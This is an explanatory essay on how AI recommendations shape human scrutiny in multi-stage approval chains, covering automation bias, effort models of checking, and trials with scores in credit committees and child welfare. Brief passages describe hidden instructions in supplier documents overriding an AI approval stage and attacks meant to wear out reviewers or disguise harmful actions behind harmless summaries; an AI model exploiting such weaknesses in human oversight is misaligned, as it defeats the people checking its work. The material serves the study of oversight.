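# How AI recommendations affect human approvers in multi-stage sign-off processes

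## How multi-stage sign-off works and where AI recommendations enter

In multi-stage sign-off, a request goes ahead only after several people have agreed to it, usually one after another. Companies use it for purchases and new suppliers, banks for loans, software teams for releases, and drug makers for batches of medicine. Each point where a named person must agree is a sign-off, or approval step. The person who prepares the request is the maker, and the person who decides at a step is the approver.

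Many of these chains now include AI systems, which process a request before the approver opens it and show the approver a verdict, a score or a flag. This output is an AI recommendation as long as the approver remains free to decide otherwise, and a decision against it is an override. It is still unclear how such recommendations affect scrutiny, the checking an approver does before deciding.

### One request, three reviews

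Suppose a company wants to buy payroll software for $180,000 a year from a supplier it has never used. The head of human resources writes a request explaining what the software does, which employee data it will hold and why the old system is inadequate. The supplier uploads its own documents through a web portal. Amazon Business advises buyers to review a new supplier's certifications, regulatory compliance, financial health, data security and anti-fraud measures, and to route the application to the relevant departments. In this company, the quality, security and finance departments share the review.

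The quality reviewer has to find out whether the product works and whether the supplier can support it. He has a trial account, the names of two existing customers, the support terms and some certificates. He may approve the request, reject it, or send it back with questions. If he phones the customers, he may learn that the software miscalculates overtime, which he couldn't learn from the certificates alone.

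The security reviewer focuses on the salary data. Her file contains the supplier's answers to a questionnaire, an outside auditor's report, the results of the latest penetration test and a list of subcontractors with access to the data. She can also approve with conditions, such as requiring the supplier to encrypt its backups before any real data is loaded.

Finance wants to know whether the supplier will still exist in two years. *Supplier approval*, a page by the workflow software seller Moxo, describes a finance team that works from financial statements, credit reports or outside risk data, and can approve a doubtful supplier conditionally or decline it. Finance also checks the supplier's bank account, because a fraudster who swaps the account number diverts every later payment. In Moxo's version, the finance review can run at the same time as the others, and a procurement director or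 supplier review board then decides based on the combined results.

Afterwards, the system keeps each approver's name, decision and time of decision, along with any comments and files they attached. But a recorded approval does not always mean that someone reviewed the item. Sage Intacct's *About supplier approvals*, a help page for an accounting system, explains that when an administrator turns on the approval feature, the software marks every existing supplier as approved and records the administrator as the person who completed the step. Sage Intacct tells administrators to review the supplier list first, but the entries look the same whether or not they do.

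### Why organisations split the decision

The basic rule behind these chains, called maker-checker or the four-eyes principle, is that one person creates a transaction and a different person confirms it. A cheque that needs two signatures is a familiar example. Separation of duties is the wider idea that nobody should control a whole process alone. In accounting, this means that one person should not authorise payments, hold the money, keep the books and reconcile them. At the payroll company, the clerk who types in the supplier's bank details must not also release the payments.

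Official guidance is largely about preventing dishonesty. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) control on separation of duties, which appears in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, is meant to reduce abuse by insiders who act without accomplices. The Missouri Office of Administration's *CC Separation of Duties* reasons that two people are much less likely to conspire than one person is to misbehave alone. NIST also has a stricter control, dual authorization, which requires two authorised people to approve an action before it can run. The text in G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53* suggests rotating that duty to reduce the risk of collusion.

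Requiring a second signature hinders theft partly because the thief must recruit or fool another person. It can catch an honest mistake only if the second person checks the work, so an approval chain can satisfy every rule about who signs and still let errors through.

Approval limits require more senior approvers for larger amounts. A team leader might sign for up to $5,000 and a department head for up to $50,000, while the payroll contract goes to the finance director. Limits save senior people's time, but they tempt makers to split one purchase into two orders just under the limit. Escalation sends a request to a more senior approver for reasons other than value, such as a disagreement between reviewers or a breach of policy.

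Auditors class approvals as preventive controls, which stop a bad payment before it leaves, rather than detective controls, which find it later. GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), the US congressional audit office's rulebook for federal agencies, emphasizes prevention. Prevention takes time, however, and the order of the steps affects how much. SAP's *For supplier management what is the perfect approval flow* (2023), a blog post from the software maker, advises against putting a small team first, because that team would have to work through every request, including those that fail later.

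### Different checks and repeated checks

The payroll supplier needs three signatures, but only one reviewer checks for each kind of fault. Finance does not open the penetration test report and would not know how to read it. If the security reviewer misses an unfixed flaw, no later reviewer will look for it. Having three reviews lets the company find a wider range of faults, but each review is a single point of failure for its own subject.

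A second person serves as a backup only if they check the same item for the same faults, which engineers call sequential redundancy. Here, that would mean a senior security analyst rereading the auditor's report, or a second clerk comparing the bank details with the bank's letter. The second check adds less if both people tend to miss the same things.

Many real steps fall somewhere in between. The procurement director at the end of the chain receives three verdicts and perhaps a one-page summary. She can confirm that the reviews took place and that their conclusions are consistent, but she can't catch an error in the security review unless she goes back to the evidence. Her signature is formally a repeated check but is weaker than that in practice, so people who judge such a chain by its number of signatures will tend to overrate it.

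### Where AI enters the chain

AI can act before any approver opens the file. SAPinsider's *SAP delivers Joule Agents across Ariba and Fieldglass in June 2026* describes an agent that takes in purchase requests by chat or email, checks them against policy, sorts them by type of spending and routes them before a buyer sees them. In ServiceNow's *AI driven supplier onboarding using Now Assist for SLO*, documentation for a widely used workflow product, one AI agent looks for duplicate supplier records and another lists the tasks and documents needed for each new supplier, based on its region and industry. An error in that list would be hard to notice, because the file would look complete to the security reviewer even if the agent had left out the penetration test.

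Next, the reviewers read what the suppliers submitted. SAP announced a feature that summarises suppliers' answers to questionnaires, and an agent that compares bids and recommends a winner. A summary may save the security reviewer from reading two hundred answers, but it also determines which of them she notices. If quality and finance get the same summary, one mistake in it can mislead all three reviewers, even though they check different things.

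AI systems also produce flags and scores. ServiceNow's validation agent compares the bank details a supplier entered with the proof document, highlights any mismatch and leaves an employee to resolve it. That flag points to a specific piece of evidence. A risk score of 20 out of 100 is harder to check, because the approver has to work out what went into it.

The most direct form of advice is a verdict. Microsoft's *Multistage and AI approvals in agent flows (preview)* describes a tool for building chains that mix human and AI stages. An AI stage takes written instructions, documents and images, and returns "approve" or "reject" with its reasons. Microsoft's worked example is an expense claim:

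1. An AI stage screens the claim. If it rejects, the process ends.
2. If it approves and the amount is $5,000 or less, the claim goes through with no human approver.
3. A larger claim goes to a manager, who can end the process by rejecting it.
4. A second AI stage then checks budget and compliance. It too can end the process.
5. Finance makes the final decision.

Only part of this process involves AI recommendations, because the software decides small claims, and all claims that an AI stage rejects, without anyone being able to override it. The manager can override the software, but under the default settings she sees only large claims that the first stage approved and any claims on which that stage could reach no decision. When a claim reaches her, she can therefore infer that the software probably found no fault, even if her screen shows no verdict.

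Microsoft still labels the tool a preview and does not intend it for production use, so the example shows a design rather than common practice. Its limits still matter for the payroll case. In its *FAQ for AI Approvals*, Microsoft lists vendor onboarding among the typical uses but cautions that it did not design the system for high-stakes decisions that affect finances or legal status. The AI stage cannot ask clarifying questions. Documents can also contain hidden instructions that override those the company using the tool wrote, and in a supplier review the supplier writes many of the documents.

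### What a later approver sees

How much a later approver learns about earlier decisions depends on the workflow's designer. In Microsoft's tool, the designer chooses the title and details for each human stage. The sample form contains an expense number, an amount and the manager's approval details. Approvers can read the AI stages' verdicts and reasons on a history page once the whole process is complete, but they can see them while deciding only if the designer arranges it. ServiceNow's product displays a live log of what its AI agents are doing and deciding.

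At the payroll company, the finance reviewer might see two green ticks, the ticks with the full reports, or nothing from the other departments. The last option is blind review, where a checker cannot see what earlier checkers or the AI concluded. Parallel reviews are often blind by accident because the other verdicts do not exist yet.

Sign-off records often don't include the reasons for an approval. ServiceNow's *Supplier approval AI agent* requires users to give a reason when they decline to activate a supplier, but only to confirm when they approve. This is sensible towards the supplier, who deserves an explanation, but it makes approving less work than declining and leaves the next reader with no record of what the approver checked.

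Earlier approvals can also become outdated. SAP's blog post mentions a budget owner who approves a request before a finance approver changes which budget will pay for it. The budget owner's approval remains, even though the money will now come from someone else's budget.

### Automation bias and its neighbours

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated cue instead of looking for evidence oneself, even when the cue is wrong. It causes two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice without checking it. For example, the security reviewer approves the payroll supplier because of a "low risk" verdict, although the auditor's report in her file lists an open flaw. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm. For example, the finance reviewer overlooks a false account number because the bank check didn't flag it.

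*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 experiments with 19,774 participants. In one experiment, 30 physicians read electrocardiograms, and wrong automated diagnoses cut accuracy from about 85% to 42% among cardiology fellows and from 86% to 27% among the other doctors. Across the review, professional experience gave the most protection against automation bias but did not eliminate it. Explanations of the AI's advice often failed to help and sometimes increased misplaced trust. People who worked harder to verify the advice made better decisions.

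Three of the 35 studies found no automation bias, because participants followed advice selectively, when it matched what they already believed. In one of them, on decisions about teachers' contracts in the Netherlands, participants were more willing to act on a low score when the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name. Romeo and Conti answer that these studies do not account for people who rely on wrong advice while claiming to distrust it. That is a fair point about other experiments, but it doesn't explain away these three results. If approvers in a sign-off process follow advice selectively, those who already liked a supplier will accept a wrong "approve" recommendation, and the rest may well reject it.

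The review supports the claim that automation bias occurs, but it cannot show how common the bias is, because Romeo and Conti selected studies that focused on automation bias or over-reliance. Nearly half of the participants (9,000) come from a single experiment on identifying aircraft. Eleven of the studies are about health care and three are about finance, and none of the listed tasks involves a chain of approvers.

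Automation complacency is one of several things that look like automation bias from outside. It means monitoring a system less because it has been reliable so far. Romeo and Conti use the two terms interchangeably for simplicity, and Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) fits both into one model based on attention, in which complacency appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. The distinction is useful in an approval queue because a complacent finance reviewer has stopped looking at the bank check at all, while a reviewer with automation bias may read the AI's verdict carefully and treat it as a substitute for the file.

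Anchoring is the pull of a first figure or impression on a later judgement, whether or not it came from a machine. Suppose a security reviewer would have given a score of 60 unaided. If she starts from the AI's score of 20, she may read the whole file and still settle on 30. Habituation is a weakening response to a prompt that has come up many times. Someone who has clicked "Yes" on four hundred supplier forms may click it on the next one out of habit, even if no AI is involved.

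Reliance on automated advice is appropriate when people use it where it is accurate and set it aside where it is not. Parasuraman and Riley call over-reliance on automation "misuse". The opposite failure, "disuse", is ignoring a reliable system. An approver who overrides good recommendations out of general suspicion also does harm.

Suppose a finance reviewer receives the recommendation "approve" and clicks yes without opening the file. The recommendation was correct and the supplier is sound. This single approval cannot show whether she has automation bias, because bias is a tendency. Most of the experiments in Romeo and Conti's review would not count it as bias, since their usual measure is agreement with wrong advice. If she knows from past audits that the system is right about such suppliers 99 times in 100, her trust may be quite reasonable. If she has no idea how accurate the system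 is, she was lucky that the recommendation was correct.

In both cases she scrutinized nothing. Her signature added nothing to what the software had already found, and she would pass on its mistake about the hundredth supplier. So an approver can make a correct decision, and even trust the software reasonably, while her approval step adds no scrutiny, whatever the law may require of her. To find out which habit she has, the company needs to see what she does when the recommendation is wrong and the file contains the evidence against it.

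### Measuring scrutiny

The figure closest to hand is the approval rate. Microsoft, for one, recommends tracking it for AI stages, along with assessing whether the decisions were correct. On its own it says very little about checking, and a short calculation shows why. Let *f* be the share of requests that are faulty, *c* the approver's catch rate (the share of faulty requests that she stops) and *r* the share of sound requests that she wrongly rejects. Then

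approval rate = 1 − *f* × *c* − (1 − *f*) × *r*

Suppose 20 of 1,000 requests are faulty. An approver who catches all 20 and rejects nothing else has an approval rate of 98%. One who rejects 20 requests at random also approves 98%, but on average catches fewer than one faulty request. One who approves everything has an approval rate of 100%, only two points higher than that of the approver who made no mistakes.

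The approval rate can also change when scrutiny does not. If an AI screen at the front of the chain lowers the share of faulty requests from 5% to 1%, a flawless approver's approval rate rises from 95% to 99% without any change in how she works. The rate of agreement with the AI is also a weak measure of scrutiny. When the AI is right 97 times in 100, a perfect approver agrees with it 97 times, while one who accepts every recommendation agrees 100 times. Override counts are informative only after someone has established which overrides were right.

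Time spent on a request is better evidence, especially when it is very long or very short. SAP's blog post treats a persistent, unexplained delay as a sign that a step may need fixing. A four-second approval of a forty-page security file deserves at least as much attention. Times between these extremes are harder to interpret, because a good summary can put the important evidence on one screen and make a shorter review just as sound. Romeo and Conti report an experiment in which 93 people chose job candidates with the help of an AI dashboard. Those who checked the recommendations more thoroughly decided more accurately. But when the dashboard showed one overall matching score instead of separate ones, people checked less and the quality of their decisions did not measurably fall.

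Logs of which documents an approver opened are more direct evidence of checking. If the security reviewer never opened the auditor's report, she did not check it in that system, but opening it does not prove that she read it. Written comments can show real work when they mention details that appear only in the file. A comment such as "Reviewed, no issues" does not show this, and requiring a comment with every approval will produce many like it.

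The catch rate is the most direct measure. A company can obtain it by planting requests with known faults in the queue, such as one from a supplier whose certificate has expired, and counting how many the approver stops. To test specifically for automation bias, each planted request should carry a wrong "approve" recommendation from the AI and include evidence in the file that contradicts that recommendation. A matching set without recommendations shows whether the approver would have missed the faults anyway.

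Planted errors have to resemble real ones, and the company must be able to withdraw them before it pays out any money. A small test also gives an imprecise catch rate. If an approver catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the measured rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. Approvers will also look harder than usual if planted errors are much more frequent than real ones, or if they learn that a test is under way.

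## The view that AI recommendations turn approval into a formality

Some researchers expect human approval to become a formality once an AI system recommends what to decide. The approver keeps signing but stops checking, so her signature no longer shows that she reviewed the decision. They argue that this happens because overseeing a system that is nearly always right erodes the attention and skill the job requires, not because approvers are lazy. Their examples come from control rooms, government offices and software work, none of which is quite like a chain of approvals for a new supplier.

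### From control rooms to AI agents

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described operators who monitor automated plants and take over when something goes wrong. Engineers install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to make sure it is working. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the operator cannot follow how it reached a result and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

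Operators also lose concentration. Bainbridge, citing studies of vigilance, wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. A classic remedy was to make operators keep a log, but "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". Approvers can fill in a compulsory comment box on an approval form just as inattentively.

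Ben Green of the University of Michigan made a similar case about government. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 policies and found that they assumed, without examination, "that people are able to effectively oversee algorithmic decision-making". Green argues that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask of them, and that the policies make faulty algorithms look safe, so agencies adopt them without fixing them. Similarly, a company manager might never test a supplier-screening tool because a human signs off on its recommendations anyway.

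The most recent version of this view concerns AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps and often ask their users for permission to continue. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that these requests cause "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. They add that long use weakens people's critical thinking and their knowledge of the work, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". They also warn of a feedback loop. If developers count every approval as a success and train their systems on it, the systems may come to produce confident, easily skimmed plans, which tired users approve even faster.

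Anthropic and Perplexity accept part of this view. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) records that both companies identify approval fatigue as a core vulnerability.

Combined and applied to a sign-off chain, these arguments rest on five premises:

1. The AI's recommendations are usually right.
2. Faulty requests therefore become rare among those it recommends approving.
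3. Checking a request costs the approver time.
4. Rejecting a request costs her more trouble than accepting it.
5. Her skill at finding faults fades without practice.

If all five hold, she will spend nearly all her checking time confirming what the AI has already told her, and she will be out of practice at spotting a fault when one appears.

### What a check is worth

A simple model of effort makes the argument more precise. Let *p* be the chance that a request is faulty, *d* the chance that a check finds the fault, *L* the loss the approver would bear if she approved a faulty request, and *c* the cost of checking. She gains from checking when

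*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose 2% of supplier requests are faulty and a check finds the fault 60% of the time. A missed fault would cost the finance reviewer $5,000, and a check takes $20 worth of her time. Each check then saves her an average of 0.02 × 0.6 × $5,000 = $60, three times its cost.

Now the company adds an AI that stops 90% of faulty requests and no sound ones. Out of 1,000 requests, 20 are faulty. The AI stops 18 of them, which leaves 2 among the 982 that reach her. For these requests *p* is about 0.2%, and a check is worth about $6, so she does better to approve without checking. The calculation is the same if the AI only labels requests instead of stopping them, as long as the request she is considering is labelled "approve".

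The table shows what happens with AIs of different quality, if she checks only when it pays.

| Faulty requests the AI stops | Faulty share of what reaches her | Value of a check | Does she check? | Faulty requests approved, per 1,000 submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | $60 | Yes | 8 |
| 60% | 0.8% | $24 | Yes | 3.2 |
| 70% | 0.6% | $18 | No | 6 |
| 90% | 0.2% | $6 | No | 2 |

An approval step can become a formality while the sign-off chain as a whole improves, because the best AI with no human checking lets fewer faults through than a careful approver with no AI. But when the AI goes from stopping 60% of faults to stopping 70%, the approver stops checking and nearly twice as many faults get through. If each fault costs the company $5,000, it still saves money overall, because it loses $14,000 more to faults but saves almost $20,000 in checking time.

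*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) reports similar jumps in a more general model, where a rational worker decides whether to hand a task to an AI and how hard to verify the output. Small differences in the ability to verify can lead to sharply different behaviour. The same can happen with two finance reviewers. If 0.7% of requests are faulty, a reviewer who finds 60% of faults gains $21 from a check and keeps checking, while a colleague who finds 55% gains about $19 and stops.

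The jump is less sharp if approvers can vary how thoroughly they check. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who chooses how many minutes to spend looking for an error. As the AI improves, a well-informed worker spends less time checking but lets errors through at the same rate, until the AI is so good that she stops checking. A reviewer with a forty-page security file is probably closer to Lijo's worker, since she can choose to read only ten pages, while someone facing a yes-or-no prompt is closer to what the table shows.

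The company could try to restore checking by increasing the approver's personal loss from a missed fault. With the 90% AI, that loss would have to rise from $5,000 to about $16,400. With an AI that stops 99% of faults, it would have to exceed $160,000, which no employer could impose on a finance clerk. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves more generally that if an employer pays a fixed reward for each correct output, the pay needed to sustain effort grows at least in proportion to 1/*p*. More elaborate schemes based only on accuracy have the same problem, though the required pay may grow more slowly. The Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, it can lead a rational manager to prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

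### Accurate recommendations and rare faults

The argument is strongest where the AI makes few errors, but Green reports high error rates among government algorithms. Officials who knew about those errors would have good reason to check, because a high *p* makes checking worth the effort. If they still sign without checking, the rarity of faults cannot explain it. They must be misinformed, overloaded, unable to find the errors, or biased. Green's argument therefore needs a different mechanism from the one in the effort model, even though in both cases officials sign without checking.

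Some evidence suggests that people check a poor system. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023) describes an experiment in which participants showed little overreliance on an AI that inspected images for faults, possibly because it was unreliable. Green also mentions child-welfare staff in Allegheny County who caught many of an algorithm's errors.

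Even when the AI is good, the approver rarely knows how good. Lijo points out that the approver could find out only by checking. To be 95% confident that no more than 0.2% of approved requests are faulty, she would need to examine about 1,500 of them thoroughly and find nothing wrong. A finance reviewer who handles a few hundred new suppliers a year would need several years to do this, and the software vendor would probably have changed the model by then.

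The faults that remain may also differ from the ones the AI removed. The AI easily stops an expired certificate but may miss a forged one, which is harder for the approver to find and costs more if she misses it. In the model, *d* falls and *L* rises as *p* falls, so a check could be worth well over $6 or well under it. Dishonest suppliers adapt too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* cites work in which Google DeepMind researchers anticipate attacks meant to wear reviewers out with requests, or to show them a harmless-looking summary of something harmful.

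### The price of checking and of saying no

Checking clearly takes time. In *Green*, a University of Michigan news item, Hindi (2025) quotes Green's remark that human overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. The burden is heavier with AI agents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files and identifies user review as a factor in 105. In 80 of these, users had allowed actions without any prompt, typically because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. In those 31 cases, *d* was close to zero, and careful reading would have gained users little.

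The best objection to this view is that the effort of checking can change. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) disputes that overreliance is inevitable. It argues that people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against the benefits, and that explanations fail to help when they don't reduce that effort. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) applies this to software review, where skimming is rational if a missed defect feels remote, and reports that people engaged more when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious. Suppose an AI marks the most important sentence in the auditor's report, and the cost of a check drops from $20 to $4. A check worth $6 is then worthwhile again, although the approver may now look only where the AI pointed.

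Mitchell and colleagues partly accept this objection, but reply that explanations can be wrong or act as anchors, and that no interface removes the fatigue of a long session. Their reply applies more to someone who answers prompts all day than to a procurement director who sees three files a week. The director also usually has more time than Bainbridge's operators, who might have had minutes or seconds to deal with a failing plant. A supplier file can usually wait a few hours, unless the company has set a target for clearing the queue. Bainbridge concluded that people working without time pressure "can be impressive problem solvers".

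Rejecting a request is often more work than approving it, as in ServiceNow's supplier tool. Green describes systems in which an override needs a written justification and a supervisor's approval. The extra work has little effect on whether the approver checks a request, because she rarely finds anything to reject. It has more effect on how she handles a mild suspicion. If a rejection costs her $500 in paperwork and arguments, and a missed fault costs her $5,000, she gains from rejecting only when she thinks the chance of a fault is above 10%. She would approve a request that she thinks has a 5% chance of being faulty, which is about 25 times the average for requests that pass the 90% AI.

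In some jobs, approvers have more to lose by saying yes than by saying no. Green cites judges who override algorithms to detain people. A judge may have more to fear from releasing someone who goes on to commit a crime than from detaining someone harmless. A security reviewer whose managers blame her for breaches but never for delays has a similar reason to say no. Many approvers can also approve with conditions or send a request back with questions, which may cause them less trouble than rejecting it.

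### Fading skill

Bainbridge argued that people recall knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and that they acquire it by using it and seeing the results. She worried that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. A finance department could be in the same position. Its senior reviewers learned to read a supplier's accounts by reading hundreds of them, and a recruit who starts with the AI's summaries may never learn how.

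In the effort model, fading skill lowers *d*, which gives a reviewer even less reason to practise. If the finance reviewer's chance of finding a fault drops from 60% to 30%, the value of a check under the 90% AI falls from $6 to $3. Bainbridge suggested that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. But training alone would not get the finance reviewer to start checking again, because even if she found every fault she looked for, a check would be worth only about $10, half its cost. The company would have to give her regular practice as part of the job.

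Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to AI as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions the user must authorise, and that AI is changing too fast for people to catch up. The difference is real, but their evidence for lasting decline is indirect. It includes users' own accounts of losing focus and a study of brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, but neither measures how well an experienced approver finds faults after a year of good recommendations.

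*The 2026 Singapore Consensus* also contains evidence against this view. Anthropic's measurements of agent use suggest that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt agents more often. They may be watching for signs of trouble instead of approving each step, which would be a sensible use of limited attention. An approver in a sign-off chain has less opportunity to do this because she typically sees a request only once, when it is complete, and has no ongoing process to interrupt.

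### When less scrutiny does harm

An approver who stops checking may have good reasons. If she knows how often the AI misses faults, bears the full loss when it misses one, and still finds that checking isn't worth the effort, then checking less is a rational response to a better system, and it would be a mistake to call it automation bias. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* makes a related point about people monitoring automation in a flight simulator. It argues that researchers need to know how much monitoring would have been optimal before they call someone complacent. By that standard, participants with highly reliable automation monitored inefficiently at first but improved over time, which does not fit the idea that complacency caused their poor performance.

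The harm begins when the approver bears less than the full loss. Suppose a missed fault costs the company $50,000, because a payment goes to a fraudster, while the finance reviewer loses $5,000 in bonuses. With the 90% AI, a check is worth about $6 to her and $61 to the company. She rationally skips it, which leaves the company on average $41 worse off per request than if she had checked. Huang and colleagues show that this gap between a worker's interests and an institution's can make her work less valuable to the institution after it introduces AI, even if she has no biases.

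Overrating the AI also causes harm. Suppose she believes it stops 90% of faulty requests, but it stops only half. A check is worth about $30 to her, but she thinks it is worth $6, so she skips it. All 10 faulty requests that get past the AI then go through, compared with 8 when she worked carefully without it. Here she acts against her own interests as well as the company's.

Trusting an AI too much tends to do more harm than trusting it too little. In Lijo's worked example, a worker needs five minutes on average to find an error, and a missed one takes ten hours to fix. If the AI's error rate is above 8.5% and she believes it is a tenth of the true rate, she spends about 12 fewer minutes on each task but loses 33.5 once the missed errors are counted. If she overestimates the error rate tenfold, she loses only about 7 minutes. Lijo also tested over-trust in an AI reviewer that compared figures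 in short briefs with company filings. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures and passed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. The test shows that a false belief about the error rate can cause this damage without any boredom or fatigue, though it is not evidence of how people behave.

To find out why an approver has stopped checking the AI's recommendations, a company can change what she knows or what she stands to lose. If she starts checking again when she learns the AI's true error rate, she had overestimated its accuracy. If she starts again when the company makes her answerable for more of the loss from a mistake, she was responding to her incentives. If neither change makes a difference and checking is clearly worthwhile, habit or automation bias is the more likely explanation.

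In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) argue that over-reliance on AI can arise "even under perfect information", because working out one's own answer takes effort. If being right is worth $100 and the effort costs $5, a rational person accepts the AI's answer even when she would be up to five percentage points more likely to be right on her own. In their experiment, 180 people classified distorted images with an AI's help. Without a bonus for independent work, they accepted the AI's suggestion without trying the task themselves in about half of cases. A bonus for every correct independent answer cut this to 13%, and a bonus offered only where the AI was unsure cut it to 20%.

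The participants responded to incentives, which fits the rational explanation. But accuracy barely changed. It was 64.3% without a bonus, 63.2% with the general bonus and 65.3% with the targeted one. Under the general bonus, many people collected the money by choosing to solve the task themselves and then entering the AI's answer. An employer who rewards visible signs of independent review could get the same result.

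In everyday work the causes are usually mixed. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. Both behaviors leave the same entry in the approval log, but for different reasons. Skipping a check under time pressure may be rational, because the check takes time from other work. Clicking through a prompt because it looks familiar is habituation, and it would continue even if faults became common again.

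## The view that AI recommendations make approvers better

The case for AI recommendations is that they do more than remove faults. In the effort model, an AI that removes most faults makes each remaining check less worthwhile, so the approver stops checking. But while an "approve" verdict lowers the chance that a request is faulty, a warning raises it, so checking that file becomes more worthwhile. A recommendation can also show the approver where to look, which makes checking easier and more likely to succeed, and it gives her a second opinion to test her own against. If her manager compares her decisions with the AI's, a careless approval may also have worse consequences for her than before.

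### Directing attention

Suppose 20 of 1,000 supplier requests are faulty. A finance reviewer who spends $20 worth of time on each request and catches 60% of the faulty ones stops 12, at a cost of $20,000. Suppose an AI then flags 50 requests, including 18 of the faulty ones. She could spend $200 worth of time on each flagged request and none on the others. If this thorough check catches 90% of the faulty requests she reviews, she stops about 16 for half the cost. If she gives the flagged requests the same quick look as before, she stops only about 11, fewer than she did without the AI.

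In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested this kind of help in a Colorado county, where teams of about five social workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The trial covered 4,681 children. For a randomly chosen group of families, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely a child was to enter foster care within two years. Children in that group later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries (p = 0.068), and a broader index of harm also fell (p = 0.046). Both results are close to the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance, so the evidence is encouraging but not conclusive.

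The teams achieved this without simply following the score. They investigated about as many families as before, and they did not investigate high-scoring children more often. The score mostly summarised a family's history with child services and left out the new allegation. Meeting notes suggest that the teams paid more attention to what the score did not cover, such as recent changes in the family. A finance reviewer with a good summary of a supplier's accounts might likewise have more time to phone the supplier's customers. She would need to know what the summary left out, however, just as the social workers knew what went into their score.

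### Scores for credit committees

*The Incentive Effect of Scores* (Paravisini and Schoar, 2015) reports a randomised trial in a setting closer to a sign-off chain. The trial took place at BancaMia, a Colombian bank that makes small unsecured loans to businesses without audited accounts. A loan officer visits the business and estimates its finances, for example by counting a restaurant's lunch customers. The officer then takes the application to a committee that also includes the branch manager and one or two credit specialists.

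The committee can approve the loan, often for a different amount, or reject it. If it can't decide, it sends the officer back for more information or refers the application to a regional manager. Referrals are expensive because a regional manager's base wage is four to eight times a loan officer's. But the committee members' bonuses depended on the loans issued, whoever made the decision, so members could refer difficult cases with little loss to themselves.

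The bank hired a consulting firm to build a statistical model that estimates an applicant's chance of default. It used only information that the loan officers already collected, so the score gave the committee no new facts about the borrower. In eight branches over four months, a research assistant sat in on the meetings and randomly assigned each application to one of three groups:

- **No score** (335 applications). The committee decided as usual.
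- **Score first** (563 applications). The committee saw the score before it discussed the application.
- **Score later** (523 applications). The committee made an interim decision, knowing that it would see the score immediately afterwards. It could then change its decision.

The assignment took place after the officer had collected the information, so officers could not prepare some files more carefully than others. The table combines the two groups that received scores.

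| Outcome | Without a score | Change with a score |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent per application | 4.7 minutes | +0.76 minutes (16.2%) |
| Committee reached a decision | 89% | +4.6 percentage points |
| Referred to the regional manager | 4.8% | −2.3 points (a 48% fall) |
| Sent back for more information | 6.3% | −1.7 points (a 27% fall) |

The last result is significant only at the 10% level. The score-later group may have taken longer partly because it made two decisions, but committees that saw the score first also spent about 13% longer. The increase was largest for applications that took a long time anyway. If the score simply replaced the committees' own checking, they should have spent less time on these applications.

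It is less clear whether the committees made better decisions. After a year, 9.5% of the loans in the no-score group were in default, compared with about 9% in each of the other groups, a difference that could easily be chance. Paravisini and Schoar also compared the eight branches with similar ones outside the trial and found that the share of loans in default fell by 1.2 percentage points. That result is significant only at the 10% level, and they did not choose the branches at random. An earlier version of the paper, Paravisini and Schoar (2013), *The Incentive Effect of IT*, also reports the share of the money lent that was in default, which hardly changed. The trial therefore shows that committees settled more cases themselves without measurable harm to the loans, but it is weak evidence that they became better at spotting bad ones.

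The gap between applications with and without scores was 8 points in the first month and had vanished by the third, as committees began to decide more of the cases without scores. Paravisini and Schoar think the members had learned to estimate the score from the file. If so, the averages in the table understate the effect, and working with the tool had taught members something instead of eroding their skill. The committees may also just have got used to deciding more cases themselves.

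### Why the delayed score points to incentives

Before they saw the score, committees that were due to receive it were already 3.9 points more likely to reach a decision than committees in the no-score group. After they saw it, the difference was 5.2 points. About 75% of the gain therefore came while both groups had the same information, although the estimates are too imprecise to take that percentage literally. This suggests that the score didn't help only by providing information. If it had, committees expecting the score should have put little effort into the interim decision and revised it once the score arrived.

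The score also changed few decisions once it arrived. Of 523 interim decisions, committees switched only eight, turning seven planned referrals into approvals and one approval into a referral. They adjusted the loan amount in 23% of cases, but the average change across all loans was $36, compared with $279 between the application and the interim decision.

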